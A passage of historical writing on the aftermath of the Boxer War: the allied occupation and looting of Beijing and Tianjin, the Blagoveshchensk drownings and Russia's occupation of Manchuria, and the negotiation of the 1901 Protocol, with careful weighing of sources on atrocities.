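The governors did not try to replace the dynasty when they had the chance. In August, with Cixi in flight, Zhang arrested and executed Tang Caichang, a reformer who was planning a rising at Hankou to restore the emperor to power. Liu and Zhang had also told the throne openly that they meant to play the powers off against one another. By blaming the war on Duan and the Boxers, the governors helped foreign governments treat it as a rebellion. Their official position was that there was no war, although *Hong Kong Merchants in New China, 1900–11* describes them as declaring themselves neutral. The official position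 gave the powers a reason to negotiate with Cixi later instead of removing her. She evidently saw that this helped her, because she kept Liu and Zhang in office and promoted Yuan to govern Zhili in 1901.

Others see the refusal as a step towards the warlords, the generals who divided China among themselves after 1916. The governors had conducted their own diplomacy, and Zhang had borrowed abroad to pay his own troops. During the summer, junks carrying 125 to 150 soldiers each arrived at Hankou several times a week. The refusal also showed publicly that the court could not make its strongest officials fight.

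The bargain in Shanghai set a dangerous precedent, but the collapse of the dynasty in 1911 and 1912 did more to produce the warlords. Provincial armies were already half a century old by 1900, and Liu had begun his career in one during the rebellions of the 1850s. The court also kept its power over appointments after 1900. It moved Zhang to Beijing in 1907 and dismissed Yuan in 1909, and neither man resisted.

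### Would the powers have made this bargain in peacetime?

The governors and the foreign powers probably would not have agreed to keep foreign forces out of the Yangzi valley before June 1900. The powers had no reason to promise this, and Britain already had a treaty right to send warships to Chinese ports. The governors had no reason to ask for it, because nobody was threatening to invade.

By late June the powers had landed only about 16,000 troops in the north and did not know whether the diplomats were alive, so they could not easily spare another army for the Yangzi. In their joint telegram of 23 June, the governors warned that more fighting around Tianjin would "necessarily" involve southern China. The threat was credible because Chinese soldiers were already fighting hard in the north.

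The war that the governors refused to join gave them some of their bargaining power, but it had also created the danger they were bargaining to avoid. They gained no new control over tariffs, courts or the Customs, and at best kept what they had held in 1899. The court later made their provinces pay a large share of the indemnity.

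## The allied occupation of Beijing and Zhili

The southern governors kept most of the fighting out of their provinces, but foreign armies held the main cities of Zhili. From August 1900 to September 1901, their officers policed Beijing, governed Tianjin, ran the railway and sent columns into the countryside. The occupiers did not replace the Qing government, and they relied on Chinese officials wherever they had no troops. Li Hongzhang, whom the court had reappointed governor-general of Zhili, negotiated for it in occupied Beijing.

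### Beijing in zones

About 16,000 allied soldiers reached Beijing on 14 and 15 August. In *Extracts from the Report of Major General Adna R. Chaffee* (1900), the American commander put the number at 30,700 by 11 September and 17,950 at the end of November. By then the Germans had the largest force in the city, with 6,100 men, most of whom had arrived after the fighting. The Russians had kept only 250.

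Each army policed its own section of the city, and an international board of police commissioners linked them. There was little order for the first three weeks. Soldiers shot people without provocation and seized vegetables, eggs and livestock from farmers on their way to market, which frightened off the labourers the armies needed. The Japanese commander was the first to promise protection to residents who stayed quiet. People moved into his section from other parts of the city, and trade recovered there soonest. The American section also filled up quickly, and the British one later. Chaffee, the American commander, thought the Chinese feared the Japanese least, and his view is fairly convincing because he had an obvious reason to praise his own men instead.

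The occupiers also employed Chinese staff. In the Japanese section, an interpreter named Kawashima Naniwa ran a school for Chinese policemen, which the Qing government kept open after the occupation. In November Li signed a testimonial thanking John Tillson, the American provost marshal, on behalf of local residents. Tillson replied that his army was the only one in history never used "as an instrument of tyranny", though it was then fighting to conquer the Philippines. Li needed American goodwill in the peace talks, so his thanks are weak evidence of what residents thought.

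Alfred von Waldersee, the German commander-in-chief, arrived in October and set up his headquarters in the Winter Palace, next to the Forbidden City. His authority was limited because the Americans and French had never formally put their troops under him. Chaffee stayed out of Waldersee's large expeditions because he thought organised resistance had collapsed and more fighting would only delay a settlement.

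### A foreign government for Tianjin

The allies governed Tianjin through a single administration, the Tianjin Provisional Government. According to the *Directory and Chronicle* (1912), they let their troops loot the city for one day and then established military rule. A council of officers ranked colonel or higher ran the government through departments for justice, police, public works and correspondence, with a separate secretariat for Chinese affairs. The government knocked down the city walls, built roads in their place, and stayed in power until 15 August 1902, almost a year after the peace settlement.

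In a despatch published in The Gazette, a British general praised this government for fighting a cholera epidemic and suppressing piracy on the river. British officers belonged to it, so he was partly praising his own side. But Yuan Shikai, who took the city back for China, also seems to have found the government's staff useful. He agreed to keep its Chinese police and its treasury, sanitary and public works staff, and said he would run them on the same lines.

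The Chinese got good drains but had no say in how foreigners spent their taxes. Chinese critics also complained that their government had lost the 2.5 million taels that Tianjin once contributed. The British ran the railway from Beijing to the coast at Shanhaiguan. It earned about 308,000 dollars a month against working expenses of 128,000, and the surplus paid for repairs, new lines and £115,000 in interest to bondholders. One extension went through the wall of Beijing to a station beside the Temple of Heaven, where emperors had prayed for good harvests.

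### Looting by auction

Soldiers began looting Beijing almost as soon as the siege ended, and diplomats and missionaries joined them within a day. James Hevia, in a chapter of Bickers and Tiedemann's collection, compares this with the sack of the Summer Palace in 1860, when British and French troops looted one imperial estate for two or three days. In 1900 the looting covered all of Beijing and nearly every town in Zhili, and it went on in the capital well into October. Most witnesses blamed some other country's troops, but Hevia concludes from their combined accounts that every army took part.

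The British organised the looting. Their commander, Alfred Gaselee, said this was necessary to keep his men contented and disciplined. Authorised search parties brought goods to the British legation, where officers auctioned them every day except Sunday for about two months. The buyers included generals, diplomats, soldiers of several armies and Chinese traders. Dealers later came from Shanghai and Hong Kong, some reportedly with orders from European auction houses.

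The sales eventually raised 330,000 dollars, probably in the Mexican silver dollars common in the treaty ports. The army divided the money into shares of 27 dollars and allotted them by rank and race. A British private received two shares and an Indian private one. Indian officers of every rank received four, the same as a British warrant officer, while the general in command received ten.

Claude MacDonald, the British minister, attended the auctions and defended the system as orderly and fair. His wife Ethel reportedly led a looting party and said, after filling 87 cases, that she "had not begun to pack". According to a journalist's diary, a British general complained that the couple had at least 185 crates. Both figures are hearsay, but several people in Beijing clearly thought that the minister's household had profited from the looting.

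American army rules forbade looting, but Leslie Grove, an army chaplain, told his wife that the rule was "utterly ineffectual". On 21 September Chaffee ordered that money from the sale of looted goods be spent on policing the American section and feeding its poor, rather than shared among the troops. Japanese officers issued guidelines for grading what their men took, with the best pieces going to the imperial household and others to museums and schools.

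The Forbidden City fared better than private houses. Chaffee and the Japanese general persuaded the other commanders to close it and guard its gates. Chaffee believed little had gone missing, though he had heard of people selling objects said to come from inside.

### Killings and rapes

In his best-known statement, written on 30 November, Chaffee estimated that for every real Boxer killed since the capture of Beijing, the troops had killed "fifty harmless coolies or laborers on farms", including women and children. He had good access to reports and little reason to exaggerate crimes by armies he was working with. But he had not counted the dead, and nobody can turn his ratio into a total without knowing how many Boxers died. *An American Report* (1901), a cable about his report printed in the Auckland Star, presented the ratio as fact.

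Troops often could not tell who was a Boxer. In September American cavalry chased some men who seemed to be carrying guns and killed one, who turned out to be holding a stick. The next month villagers asked a Japanese-led column to attack a nearby village full of "Boxers". The soldiers arrived to find French and Italian flags, a detachment of Italian sailors and about 1,200 Catholics. Boxers had besieged the Catholics for months, and the Catholics had since begun raiding their neighbours for food. The Italians had burned one of the neighbouring villages the day before, after someone fired on them.

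The accounts of atrocities vary in quality. Gadhadhar Singh, an Indian soldier in the British force, published a book in Hindi about what he saw during his 13 months in China, including soldiers who hunted people for sport. Singh was loyal to Britain but felt increasing sympathy for the Chinese, whom he regarded as fellow Asians. E. J. Dillon, a British journalist, said he had seen the mutilated bodies of women whom soldiers had raped and killed, but he did not witness the attacks. He also used interviews about German atrocities from newspapers in Bremen and Frankfurt, and these are harder to check.

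Other claims are unproven. The Japanese journalist Sawara Tokusuke wrote that allied soldiers had raped all seven daughters of Yulu, the late governor-general, and the wife and a daughter of Chongqi, a Mongol nobleman. According to Chongqi's official Chinese biography, however, his family killed themselves when the city fell. A French commander reportedly dismissed complaints of rape as the "gallantry of the French soldier".

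Rape was certainly widespread, since witnesses from several armies described it and blamed troops of different nationalities. Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. Estimates of all deaths in the war run from tens of thousands to about 100,000, but they combine soldiers, Boxers, Christians and other civilians, so they do not show how many people died under the occupation.

### Baoding and the punitive expeditions

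When German troops left Bremerhaven on 27 July 1900, Kaiser Wilhelm II told them to give no quarter and take no prisoners. He wanted them to make Germany as feared in China as the Huns under Attila had been in Europe. His officials left the Huns out of the published text, but local reporters had already taken down what he said. The speech probably influenced the later expeditions, in which Germans took the largest part, but it cannot explain the atrocities of August, when few German soldiers had reached north China.

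The biggest expedition went to Baoding, the provincial capital, where Boxers had killed 15 Protestant missionaries and their children that summer. About 8,000 men set out in October in two columns of similar size, one from Beijing and one from Tianjin, with Gaselee in overall command. They met no serious resistance. Chinese troops had orders to keep out of their way, but some moved too slowly and suffered losses. Grote Hutcheson, an American captain who travelled with the expedition as an observer, reported that French troops burned every village they came to on a 99-mile march and put French flags in the ruins.

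At Baoding an international commission investigated the murders of the missionaries and condemned three officials to death: a colonel, the commander of the Manchu garrison, and Tingyong, who was in charge of the provincial government. Soldiers beheaded them on 6 November near the city wall, at the place where Boxers had killed five of the missionaries. The allies also demanded a fine from the city, blew up parts of its walls and destroyed temples that they connected with the Boxers. The commission at least heard evidence, which did not happen for most villagers accused of being Boxers. But it took extraterritoriality much further than ever before, because foreign officers were trying Chinese officials on Chinese soil for failing in their duties to China's own government.

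In November Waldersee sent another 1,200 men to Kalgan, a trading town near the Great Wall, under a German colonel, Yorck von Wartenburg, who died of stove fumes on the way back. The usual count is 46 expeditions between mid-December and the end of April 1901, 35 of them entirely German. This leaves out the expeditions to Baoding and Kalgan and the many small raids of the autumn. By that count, most of the expeditions came after Chaffee made his estimate. The columns searched for weapons, shot suspected Boxers, burned houses and collected fines.

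In late November Waldersee told the Italian commander that troops should not enforce local people's claims for lost property, because they might be used for private revenge and doing so would never calm the population. His own expeditions continued for another five months, keeping his soldiers busy and putting pressure on the court while the diplomats negotiated.

In the last large operation, in April 1901, German and French troops went to the mountain passes into Shanxi. Chinese forces had defended these passes since the previous summer, as Roger Thompson describes in the same collection. Li Hongzhang wanted the Chinese forces to withdraw, and an imperial decree ordered them to give way. The allies did not occupy Shanxi.

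### Mark Twain and the missionaries

American missionaries sought compensation for Chinese Christians whose homes the Boxers had destroyed, without waiting for a peace treaty. In September, William Ament, a Congregational missionary in Beijing, guided an American cavalry patrol through villages east of the city. When the patrol's Chinese guides began to loot a house, the captain made them return what they had taken. Officers came to suspect that missionaries wanted soldiers to accompany them mainly to frighten villagers.

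In documents attached to Chaffee's report, Ament's colleague E. G. Tewksbury asked for an escort around Tongzhou so that converts could go home and villages could settle their claims. He listed settlements, made or pending, that totalled 16,150 taels and 96 acres of land. They covered 184 destroyed houses and the people killed, whom he counted village by village. Chaffee reckoned that compensation for a death came to 25 taels in one village and 500 in another. He compared the system to "squeeze", the treaty-port word for extortion by officials.

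More seriously, P. W. Guiney, the lieutenant in charge of the escort, reported that in at least one village the men who had done the damage collected the money from neighbours who had always been peaceful, and that the headmen probably kept a large surplus. Tewksbury told Guiney that he did not know the names or whereabouts of the owners of the destroyed property.

On Christmas Eve 1900 the New York *Sun* published an interview in which Ament defended such collections and said that the Germans' "mailed fist" worked better than the Americans' soft hand. Mark Twain, already a leading critic of the war in the Philippines, replied in February 1901 with "To the Person Sitting in Darkness". He attacked Ament for making poor peasants pay for other people's crimes, and emphasized the *Sun*'s statement that the fines were 13 times the losses.

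That figure was wrong because it came from a garbled cable. Ament had reported fines of one-third on top of compensation for the losses. Judson Smith, of the mission board that employed Ament, demanded an apology from Twain. Twain answered in "To My Missionary Critics" that taking a third too much from innocent people was still theft. Smith and another missionary, Gilbert Reid, argued that missionaries had looted only to feed destitute converts, and Reid wrote an article called "The Ethics of Loot".

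The missionaries faced a real emergency, since thousands of converts had lost their homes and winter was coming. Twain should also have corrected his figure more graciously. But Guiney's report supports Twain's main charge, because a collective fine is hard to defend when the guilty men collect it.

The debate extended beyond Ament. Some American Protestants had opposed the intervention from the start. The University of Illinois Library's *Boxer Rebellion* quotes a Protestant journal of August 1900 that blamed the uprising on foreign "greed and injustice". The British lawyer John MacDonnell argued that the looting broke the Hague Convention of 1899, which banned pillage, and that Britain's prize system encouraged soldiers to loot. Defenders of the reprisals replied that the Boxers had murdered women and children, and that wars had always been fought this way. Li Hongzhang supposedly suggested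 amending the Bible to read "Thou shalt not steal, but thou mayst loot", though the story comes second-hand from a photographer.

### Violence as a lesson

In *English Lessons* (2003), Hevia argues that the powers used violence to teach the Chinese to submit. In his view, the executions, ruined walls and ceremonies were meant to convince officials and villagers that resistance was hopeless and to show them how to treat foreigners in future.

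The march through the Forbidden City on 28 August fits this argument. Chaffee opposed any lasting occupation of the palace, but the foreign ministers all insisted that troops should at least enter it. Otherwise, they said, the Chinese would believe that the allies had been defeated at its walls. The beheadings at Baoding fit too, because the allies chose the site for its meaning. In September MacDonald wanted to burn a town in the hills west of Beijing, where the British legation's summer home had stood. The American general James Wilson refused. After he left, British troops blew up a famous white pagoda nearby, although Chaffee pointed out that it had nothing to do with the Boxer movement.

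The argument works less well for ordinary looting and rape. Soldiers who stole furs or attacked women mostly did it because nobody stopped them, and shooting a farmer on his way to market could not teach him a lesson. Chaffee noticed that people came back and trade resumed wherever officers restrained their men, so restraint got more cooperation than terror did. Robert Hart, the head of the Customs, feared that Chinese converts would regard looting and vengeance as Christian virtues for the next century.

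### Tracing the loot

Museums rarely labelled objects as loot taken from Beijing in 1900. Hevia thinks the public scandal put them off, whereas owners had proudly advertised pieces from the Summer Palace after 1860. By 1900 dealers and curators also had a standard vocabulary for Chinese art, so they could describe a vase by its period and glaze without mentioning how it had left China.

A few objects were later returned to China. The French government returned a bronze lion that one of its generals had sent to Paris. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to return the astronomical instruments its troops had taken from the Beijing observatory. East Germany returned a Boxer banner and other items in 1955, and the Indian army returned a bell from the Temple of Heaven in 1994.

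Systematic research began much later. *How German museums are reassessing their imperial Chinese treasures* (South China Morning Post) traces the German work partly to Knödel, a Hamburg curator who had been listing suspicious objects. Seven German museums then started a joint project with the Palace Museum in Beijing. *Traces of the 'Boxer War' in German Museum Collections* (Staatliche Museen zu Berlin) refers to hundreds of looted objects, while researchers quoted by The Art Newspaper (2022) thought there were probably thousands. In 2024, *Germany's discussion of restitution for looted Chinese artifacts deserves credit*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, welcomed the talks but complained that earlier debates had concentrated on African objects.

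Switzerland sent no troops to China, but its museums also have some of the loot. In *Final report for the project to research the provenance of cultural heritage*, Flitsch and Filipiak (2024) listed 191 objects that were either looted or needed closer study, and had proof of looting for only a minority. One clear case is a cannon barrel in Bern, which Waldersee's forces took from the observatory. A strong candidate is a set of 16 carved wooden panels in Zurich, whose index card gives their origin as "the plundering of Peking". An ancestral portrait is more doubtful. Families did not normally sell such pictures, and soldiers did plunder ancestral temples, but the Swiss merchant who bought this one worked in Canton from 1908 and could have acquired it in some other way.

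The German museums and the Palace Museum have since produced a research guide, *Tracing Loot from the Boxer War in China*. It was first presented in Germany on 25 September 2026, according to the Humboldt Forum's *A document relating to the "Boxer War"*. The guide is meant to help curators identify looted objects, which they must do before they can discuss returning them. Many other pieces are still in private collections and the estates of soldiers' families.

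## The Russian occupation of Manchuria

While the allies marched on Beijing, Russia fought a separate war in Manchuria, the three Chinese provinces northeast of the Great Wall, where no other foreign power had an army. The region was the homeland of the Manchus, the Qing emperors' own people. In 1896 the Qing court had let Russia build the Chinese Eastern Railway across Manchuria as a shortcut to the Russian port of Vladivostok, and in 1898 it allowed a branch south to Port Arthur.

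### Attacks on the railway

In the early summer of 1900, Boxers and Chinese soldiers began burning stations and bridges, tearing up track and cutting telegraph wires. On 26 June Russia ordered troops into Manchuria from Siberia, the Pacific coast and European Russia.

Asakawa (1904), in *The Russo-Japanese Conflict*, finds it hard to say which side started the war between Russia and China in Manchuria. He was a Japanese historian in the United States, writing while Japan was fighting Russia. He thinks the Russians had heard many rumours of danger before they moved, but that their arrival made the attacks worse. The Chinese court had called for war five days before the Russian order, so Russia had good reason to expect trouble. But it also had older ambitions. In 1897 one of its diplomats declared that the Chinese provinces on its border must not come under any other country's influence.

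### The drownings at Blagoveshchensk

Blagoveshchensk was a Russian town of about 38,000 people on the north bank of the Amur River, which formed the border. About 4,000 Chinese merchants, craftsmen, servants and labourers lived there. In the spring of 1900 a commission of local officials and employers called the Chinese presence "useful and necessary", according to *Blagoveshchensk Massacre and Beyond* (Glebov, 2023). Chinese workers mined about 60 per cent of the district's gold.

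On 15 July (2 July in the Russian calendar) Chinese guns across the river opened fire on the town. The shelling lasted 13 days but killed only five people and destroyed no buildings (Dyatlov, *The Blagoveshchensk Drowning*, 2012). Residents still panicked. Many of the troops were away, and people feared that their Chinese neighbours would set the town on fire. The military governor, Konstantin Gribsky, had assured Chinese residents a few weeks earlier that they could safely stay, but he now ordered the police to send them across the river.

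On 17 July about 80 reservists armed with axes marched the first party of Chinese to a village upstream, killing people who could not keep up. The village belonged to Cossacks, soldier-settlers who guarded the frontier, and its headman refused to lend boats because Chinese troops might use them to attack. The police chief later reported that a barge big enough for 500 people had been at the bank. The Cossacks drove the Chinese into the river with whips and bayonets, and shot at them for about half an hour. The Amur was some 200 metres wide there, with a strong current, and most of the party drowned. Guards brought smaller groups to the river over the next few days, and few of those people survived either.

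Dyatlov puts the dead at about 5,000. Official reports gave much lower figures, and *"The Blagoveshchensk Panic" of the Year 1900* (Sorokina, 2012) traces how these reports changed as they moved up the hierarchy. The police officer in charge wrote of about 1,300 people, most of whom had supposedly swum across. Two days later, Cossack witnesses told an inquiry that only 100 to 300 had survived. Gribsky then told his superior that 800 Chinese had "wished to leave" and that some had drowned. When the general staff asked about the killings, officials sent a report with phrases such as "many of them drowned" in code.

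The low figures protected the men who wrote them, but 5,000 is probably too high for the drownings alone. Some of the town's 4,000 Chinese residents survived in hiding or in custody, so the drownings could have reached 5,000 only if many seasonal workers were also there. That figure is more plausible as a total for the whole province.

The killing spread well beyond the town. Cossacks took 42 Chinese, mostly merchants, off a river steamer and shot them. A rural police officer told peasant militiamen to "annihilate" any Chinese they caught. About 20,000 Chinese and Manchus lived in 64 villages east of the Zeya, a tributary of the Amur. The villages were on the Russian side of the border, but an 1858 treaty had left them under Qing government. Cossacks and peasants burned most of the villages, killed some of the inhabitants and drove out the rest. By September, Russian settlers were harvesting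 the villagers' fields.

Many accounts rely on Lev Deich, an exiled socialist who blamed the authorities, but Sorokina points out that he did not see the drownings and repeated many rumours. Glebov puts more emphasis on the ordinary people who joined in. Most of the commission's members had profited from Chinese labour, while many of the killers probably competed with the Chinese for work and trade. Residents also looted Chinese shops and escaped their debts to Chinese lenders.

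Officials lost control of a mob, but they also encouraged killing. When village elders asked what to do with the Chinese, Colonel Volkovinsky, who commanded the province's Cossacks, said the elders "must be mad" to keep asking and told them to kill the Chinese. Dyatlov finds no similar massacres elsewhere on the Russian side of the border, which suggests that Gribsky could have prevented this one. In 1902 three ministers closed the investigation without a trial. Volkovinsky spent three months under arrest, and Gribsky lost his post but later governed another province.

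### The conquest

Russian troops crossed the Amur at Blagoveshchensk in early August, while other columns advanced from the east, west and south. On 5 August Russia took over the administration of Yingkou, Manchuria's treaty port. Its troops took Mukden, the old Manchu capital, at the beginning of October. By then they held nearly all the main towns, and they captured a few remaining places near the Korean border in December.

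Estimates of the Russian force range from 58,000 to 200,000 men. The highest figures probably include mobilised soldiers who arrived too late to fight, since Asakawa cites an estimate of only 30,000 in Manchuria by August. Russia reported 242 killed and 1,283 wounded. There is no reliable count of the Chinese dead, but at least several thousand soldiers died, many of them from Manchu garrisons. Asakawa also mentions a figure of 25,000 civilians for all the reported massacres, but only as hearsay.

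Some Russian commanders already regarded the Amur's southern bank as theirs. On 14 August one general wrote that his army had turned the river into "an internal waterway". The war minister, Alexei Kuropatkin, responded to calls for annexation by saying that the tsar had decided not to take any Chinese territory. Russia instead sought treaties that would leave Chinese officials in office under Russian supervision.

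### The terms Russia wanted

On 25 August Russia promised to leave Manchuria once the region was calm, unless the actions of other powers prevented it. It insisted that the matter concerned only Russia and China. Meanwhile, it tried to win Chinese goodwill by withdrawing its troops from Beijing to Tianjin, encouraging the other powers to do the same, and refusing to join their demand for the execution of provincial officials. The Times correspondent George Morrison thought Russia was trying to make China more willing to sign a treaty on Manchuria.

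Russia first negotiated with a local official, Zengqi, the military governor at Mukden. In November 1900, his delegates signed an agreement with representatives of Admiral Yevgeni Alekseyev, the Russian commander at Port Arthur. Zengqi would regain the civil government of Fengtian, Manchuria's southernmost province. In return, he had to disband his soldiers, surrender their weapons, dismantle his forts, and provide the Russian troops with food and lodging. He also had to report important measures to a Russian resident with "general powers of control".

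The Russian foreign minister, Vladimir Lamsdorff, described this agreement as a temporary arrangement between local authorities. That was true, but it could have lasted a long time, because according to a member of Parliament quoted in Hansard (1902), it would stay in force until the two sides signed a permanent convention or both governors agreed to change it. Zengqi's delegate had no authority from the court. The court dismissed Zengqi, but Russia got him reinstated.

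In February 1901 Lamsdorff presented China's minister in St Petersburg with a much broader draft. Russia never published the text, but the British minister in Beijing and Morrison obtained similar versions. Under the draft, China could have no army in Manchuria until the railway was finished and would have to dismiss senior officials to whom Russia objected. China would also need Russian consent to grant mining or railway concessions to other foreigners in Manchuria, Mongolia or the far west, or to build railways there itself. Russia also wanted a railway line towards Beijing.

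Li Hongzhang, one of the court's two negotiators, was ready to sign a separate agreement with Russia. Liu Kunyi and Zhang Zhidong, the governors who had kept the Yangzi out of the war, urged the court to refuse. On 28 February the emperor asked Britain, Japan, Germany and the United States to mediate. Britain and Japan strongly advised China not to sign.

Russia then narrowed the ban on concessions to cover only Manchuria and agreed to let China station some troops there, but gave the court two weeks to accept. The court let the deadline pass, although its negotiators warned that Russia would now stay permanently. On 5 April Russia announced that it had dropped the talks and would keep its temporary administration in place. China had signed away no rights, but it still could not remove the Russian army.

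The powers that supported China did so for their own reasons. Japan, for example, cared more about Korea than about Manchuria. In July 1900 its foreign minister had approved a draft treaty that would have given Russia a free hand in Manchuria and Japan a free hand in Korea (Nish, 1966). Japan's envoy in St Petersburg advised his government not to present it yet.

Britain first looked to Germany for help. *The Russo-Japanese War* explains that Germany, as an ally, could have tied down Russian troops on Russia's western frontier. But in March 1901 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, said he could imagine nothing that Germany regarded "with more indifference" than Manchuria. Britain turned to Japan, and the two countries signed an alliance on 30 January 1902. Damski's *Dyplomacja brytyjska wobec zabiegów Rosji o wyłączne wpływy w Mandżurii* attributes Britain's decision to events in China.

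### The promise to withdraw

Li Hongzhang died in November 1901, during a new round of talks, and left Prince Qing to continue them. Russia offered to withdraw over three years, and Prince Qing persuaded it to accept two. But Russia also wanted the Russo-Chinese Bank, which it backed, to have first refusal on financing Manchuria's industry. In January 1902 Prince Qing told the American minister that China would never get better terms by holding out. The United States objected that the bank would have a monopoly.

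Britain and Japan announced their alliance on 12 February. Within two months Russia had accepted nearly all of Qing's counter-proposals, and the final convention gave the bank no such privilege. Asakawa reports the view that the alliance was partly responsible, and the timing supports it. Russia recognised Manchuria as "an integral part" of China, according to the text in the Directory and Chronicle's *The Manchurian Convention* (1904). Russia agreed on 8 April 1902 to leave in three stages.

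| Deadline | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 1902 | Southwestern Fengtian, as far as the Liao River | Russian troops left |
| 8 April 1903 | The rest of Fengtian, and Jilin | Russia did not complete the withdrawal |
| 8 October 1903 | Heilongjiang | Russian troops stayed |

The convention gave Russia several ways to avoid leaving. Russia had to withdraw only if there were no disturbances and no other power interfered. China had to protect every Russian in Manchuria, but until the withdrawal was complete it could keep only as many troops there as Russian officers approved. In 1901 a British consul reported that Russia had limited the governor's force in Fengtian to 6,500 men, which left more than 10,000 others armed and unemployed. Some of them probably became bandits, and Russian officers used the fear of bandits to justify the occupation.

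The convention also did not mention Russia's railway guards. They had numbered 2,000 or 3,000 before the war, and by September 1902 the same consul heard that Russia had fixed their number at 30,000. Several observers said that many of the troops who left Chinese towns went only as far as new Russian settlements beside the railway. At Mukden the Russians built barracks for 6,000 men, partly with bricks from the wall of a Chinese temple. Russia's ambassador in Washington later wrote that 60,000 to 70,000 soldiers had remained in Manchuria.

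In April 1903, when its second troop withdrawal was due, Russia made seven new demands of China. Russian ministers had long disagreed about the Far East, and Lukoianov argues that after 1897 Russian policy there usually combined their conflicting views. Sergei Witte, the finance minister, advised the tsar to withdraw the army from Manchuria, while Kuropatkin wanted Russia to keep a presence there. Alexander Bezobrazov, a speculator, had also interested the tsar in a timber company on the Korean border.

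Kuropatkin blamed Bezobrazov for the war with Japan, in memoirs that The Spectator (1908) summarised. He said he had opposed the timber scheme from the start and that the withdrawal had already begun. Kuropatkin had commanded the Russian army in that war and lost, so he had good reason to blame somebody else. The scheme alarmed Japan, but it does not fully explain why Russia stayed. Russia had spent millions of roubles on Port Arthur, which would be much harder to hold if China controlled the territory behind it.

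### The war between Russia and Japan

In July 1903 Japan opened talks with Russia about both Manchuria and Korea. When the talks failed, Japan broke off relations and attacked Port Arthur in February 1904. The two armies fought mostly on Chinese soil, while the Qing government declared itself neutral. Japan captured Port Arthur in January 1905 and Mukden in March, and destroyed a Russian fleet in May.

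In the Treaty of Portsmouth, signed in September 1905, Russia and Japan agreed to withdraw their armies and return Manchuria to Chinese administration. Russia transferred to Japan its lease on Liaodong, which included Port Arthur, and the railway from Port Arthur to Changchun with its coal mines. Russia kept its railway in the north, and both countries could station guards along their lines. China was not represented at the peace conference, but it accepted the transfers in a treaty with Japan that December.

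Russia already had ambitions in Manchuria, and attacks by the Boxers and the Qing army gave it a much better excuse to send an army. Sorokopudova and Dragunov, in *Plans of the Russian administration in the Boxer Uprising in 1900–1901*, argue that Russia strengthened its railway rights but damaged its relations with Japan, Britain and China, which made its dominance temporary. China helped keep it temporary by refusing to sign a treaty with Russia in 1901, since a signed treaty would have been harder to undo. But China probably could not have held out without British and Japanese support, and the Russians left the south only when a Japanese army drove them out.

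China regained the civil government it had held in all three provinces before the war, but not the 64 villages beyond the Amur. The railways and the Liaodong lease remained under foreign control, now divided between Russia and Japan instead of held by Russia alone. The troops that Japan kept in the leased territory and along its railway later became the Kwantung Army, which seized Manchuria in 1931.

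## The 1901 Protocol and why China was not partitioned

Russia bargained separately over Manchuria but also joined the other powers in Beijing to settle the war as a whole. Eleven states took part: the eight that had sent troops, plus Belgium, Spain and the Netherlands, which also had legations there. Li Hongzhang and Prince Qing negotiated for China, but they had to consult a court that had fled to Xi'an, far to the southwest. The two sides signed the Protocol on 7 September 1901, more than a year after the relief of the legations. Much of the delay came from disagreements among the powers.

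### Drafting the joint note

*Mr. Conger to Mr. Hay* (Conger, 1900) reported in October that Li and Qing had opened with their own draft. China would admit that besieging the legations had broken international law, pay for foreigners' losses and accept changes to its trade treaties. The powers would agree to an armistice and withdraw their troops in stages once they had settled the indemnity. Each power would then sign a separate treaty with China, which would have let the court bargain with them one at a time. Conger thought it useless to meet the Chinese until the powers had agreed among themselves.

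The powers worked instead from a French list of six demands: punishment of the leading culprits, a ban on arms imports, an indemnity, permanent legation guards, the demolition of the Dagu forts, and foreign garrisons on the route from the coast to Beijing. Over the next few weeks the ministers in Beijing doubled the list. Conger complained that when China dismissed officials for allowing attacks on foreigners, it usually gave them another post and sometimes a promotion, so he proposed barring them from office for life. Alfons Mumm, the new German minister, asked that a Chinese prince apologise in Berlin. The Italian minister wanted China to have a proper foreign ministry. Ernest Satow, who had replaced MacDonald as British minister, wanted better commercial treaties. Russia's minister objected that trade had nothing to do with these negotiations, and France supported him, but most of the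 others backed Satow.

Japan's foreign minister, Aoki Shuzo, warned that an arms ban would leave the Chinese government unable to keep order. He also expected the ban to fail, since China could hire foreign instructors and make its own weapons. The ministers negotiating the protocol eventually made the ban temporary.

The ministers then quarrelled over the draft's demand for the "death penalty" for the leading officials and its description of the terms as "irrevocable". The United States objected to both phrases. On 4 December Conger persuaded most of his colleagues to ask for the "severest punishment" instead of the death penalty. Russia's minister had orders to sign only if the death penalty was removed, and the British and Japanese ministers also helped. The German, Austrian and Italian ministers voted against the change but promised to sign anyway. Six ministers still wanted to keep "irrevocable",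 because they expected the Chinese to quibble over anything that looked negotiable. The word stayed in the final note, and Conger, who had misread his instructions, signed after the others.

Washington normally avoided joint action with European governments, but Conger had argued that a joint note would be "much more effective" than separate ones. The powers dated the note 22 December and handed it to Prince Qing at the Spanish legation on 24 December. Li was ill and sent an apology, according to The Spectator (1900). The emperor accepted all twelve of the note's demands by decree on 27 December.

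The court had good reasons to accept the note so quickly. It asked for no land, and the powers had not named Cixi among the people they wanted to punish. Some of her advisers wanted to fight on from the interior, where the allies would have had trouble following. In February the court told its subjects that the settlement left China's sovereignty and territory intact. China did keep its territory, but foreign garrisons would take away much of its sovereignty.

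The note's "irrevocable" terms still left much to argue about, because they gave no figure for the indemnity, no boundaries for the legation quarter and no complete list of officials to punish.

### The fight over the death sentences

The court had tried to settle the punishments itself. In a decree of 25 September 1900, which Conger summarised, the emperor accepted a share of the blame, stripped three princes of their titles and referred Prince Duan and several others to Chinese tribunals. The decree did not mention Yuxian or Dong Fuxiang. Conger plausibly suggested that this was because the court was then staying in Yuxian's provincial capital, with Dong's army all around it.

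A second decree, on 13 November, banished Yuxian to the frontier and confined Duan for life in Mukden, which Russian troops had captured the month before. It again postponed Dong's case because he commanded imperial troops. The diplomats called these penalties "inadequate and absurd". Li told the diplomats that Cixi would never agree to execute princes, and that he had taken a personal risk by denouncing them to her. Liu Kunyi and Zhang Zhidong also urged the powers to accept banishment for members of the imperial family.

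On 5 February 1901 the two sides met to discuss the accused men. Bernardo de Cólogan, the Spanish minister and senior diplomat, read out a charge against each man, and Conger sent the text to Washington. Some charges were specific. Prince Zhuang had commanded the Boxers in Beijing and run the city's police, and the diplomats blamed him for a notice offering 30 to 50 taels for each foreigner captured alive, including women and children. Other charges went beyond the evidence, such as the claim that Yuxian had killed missionaries with his own hands.

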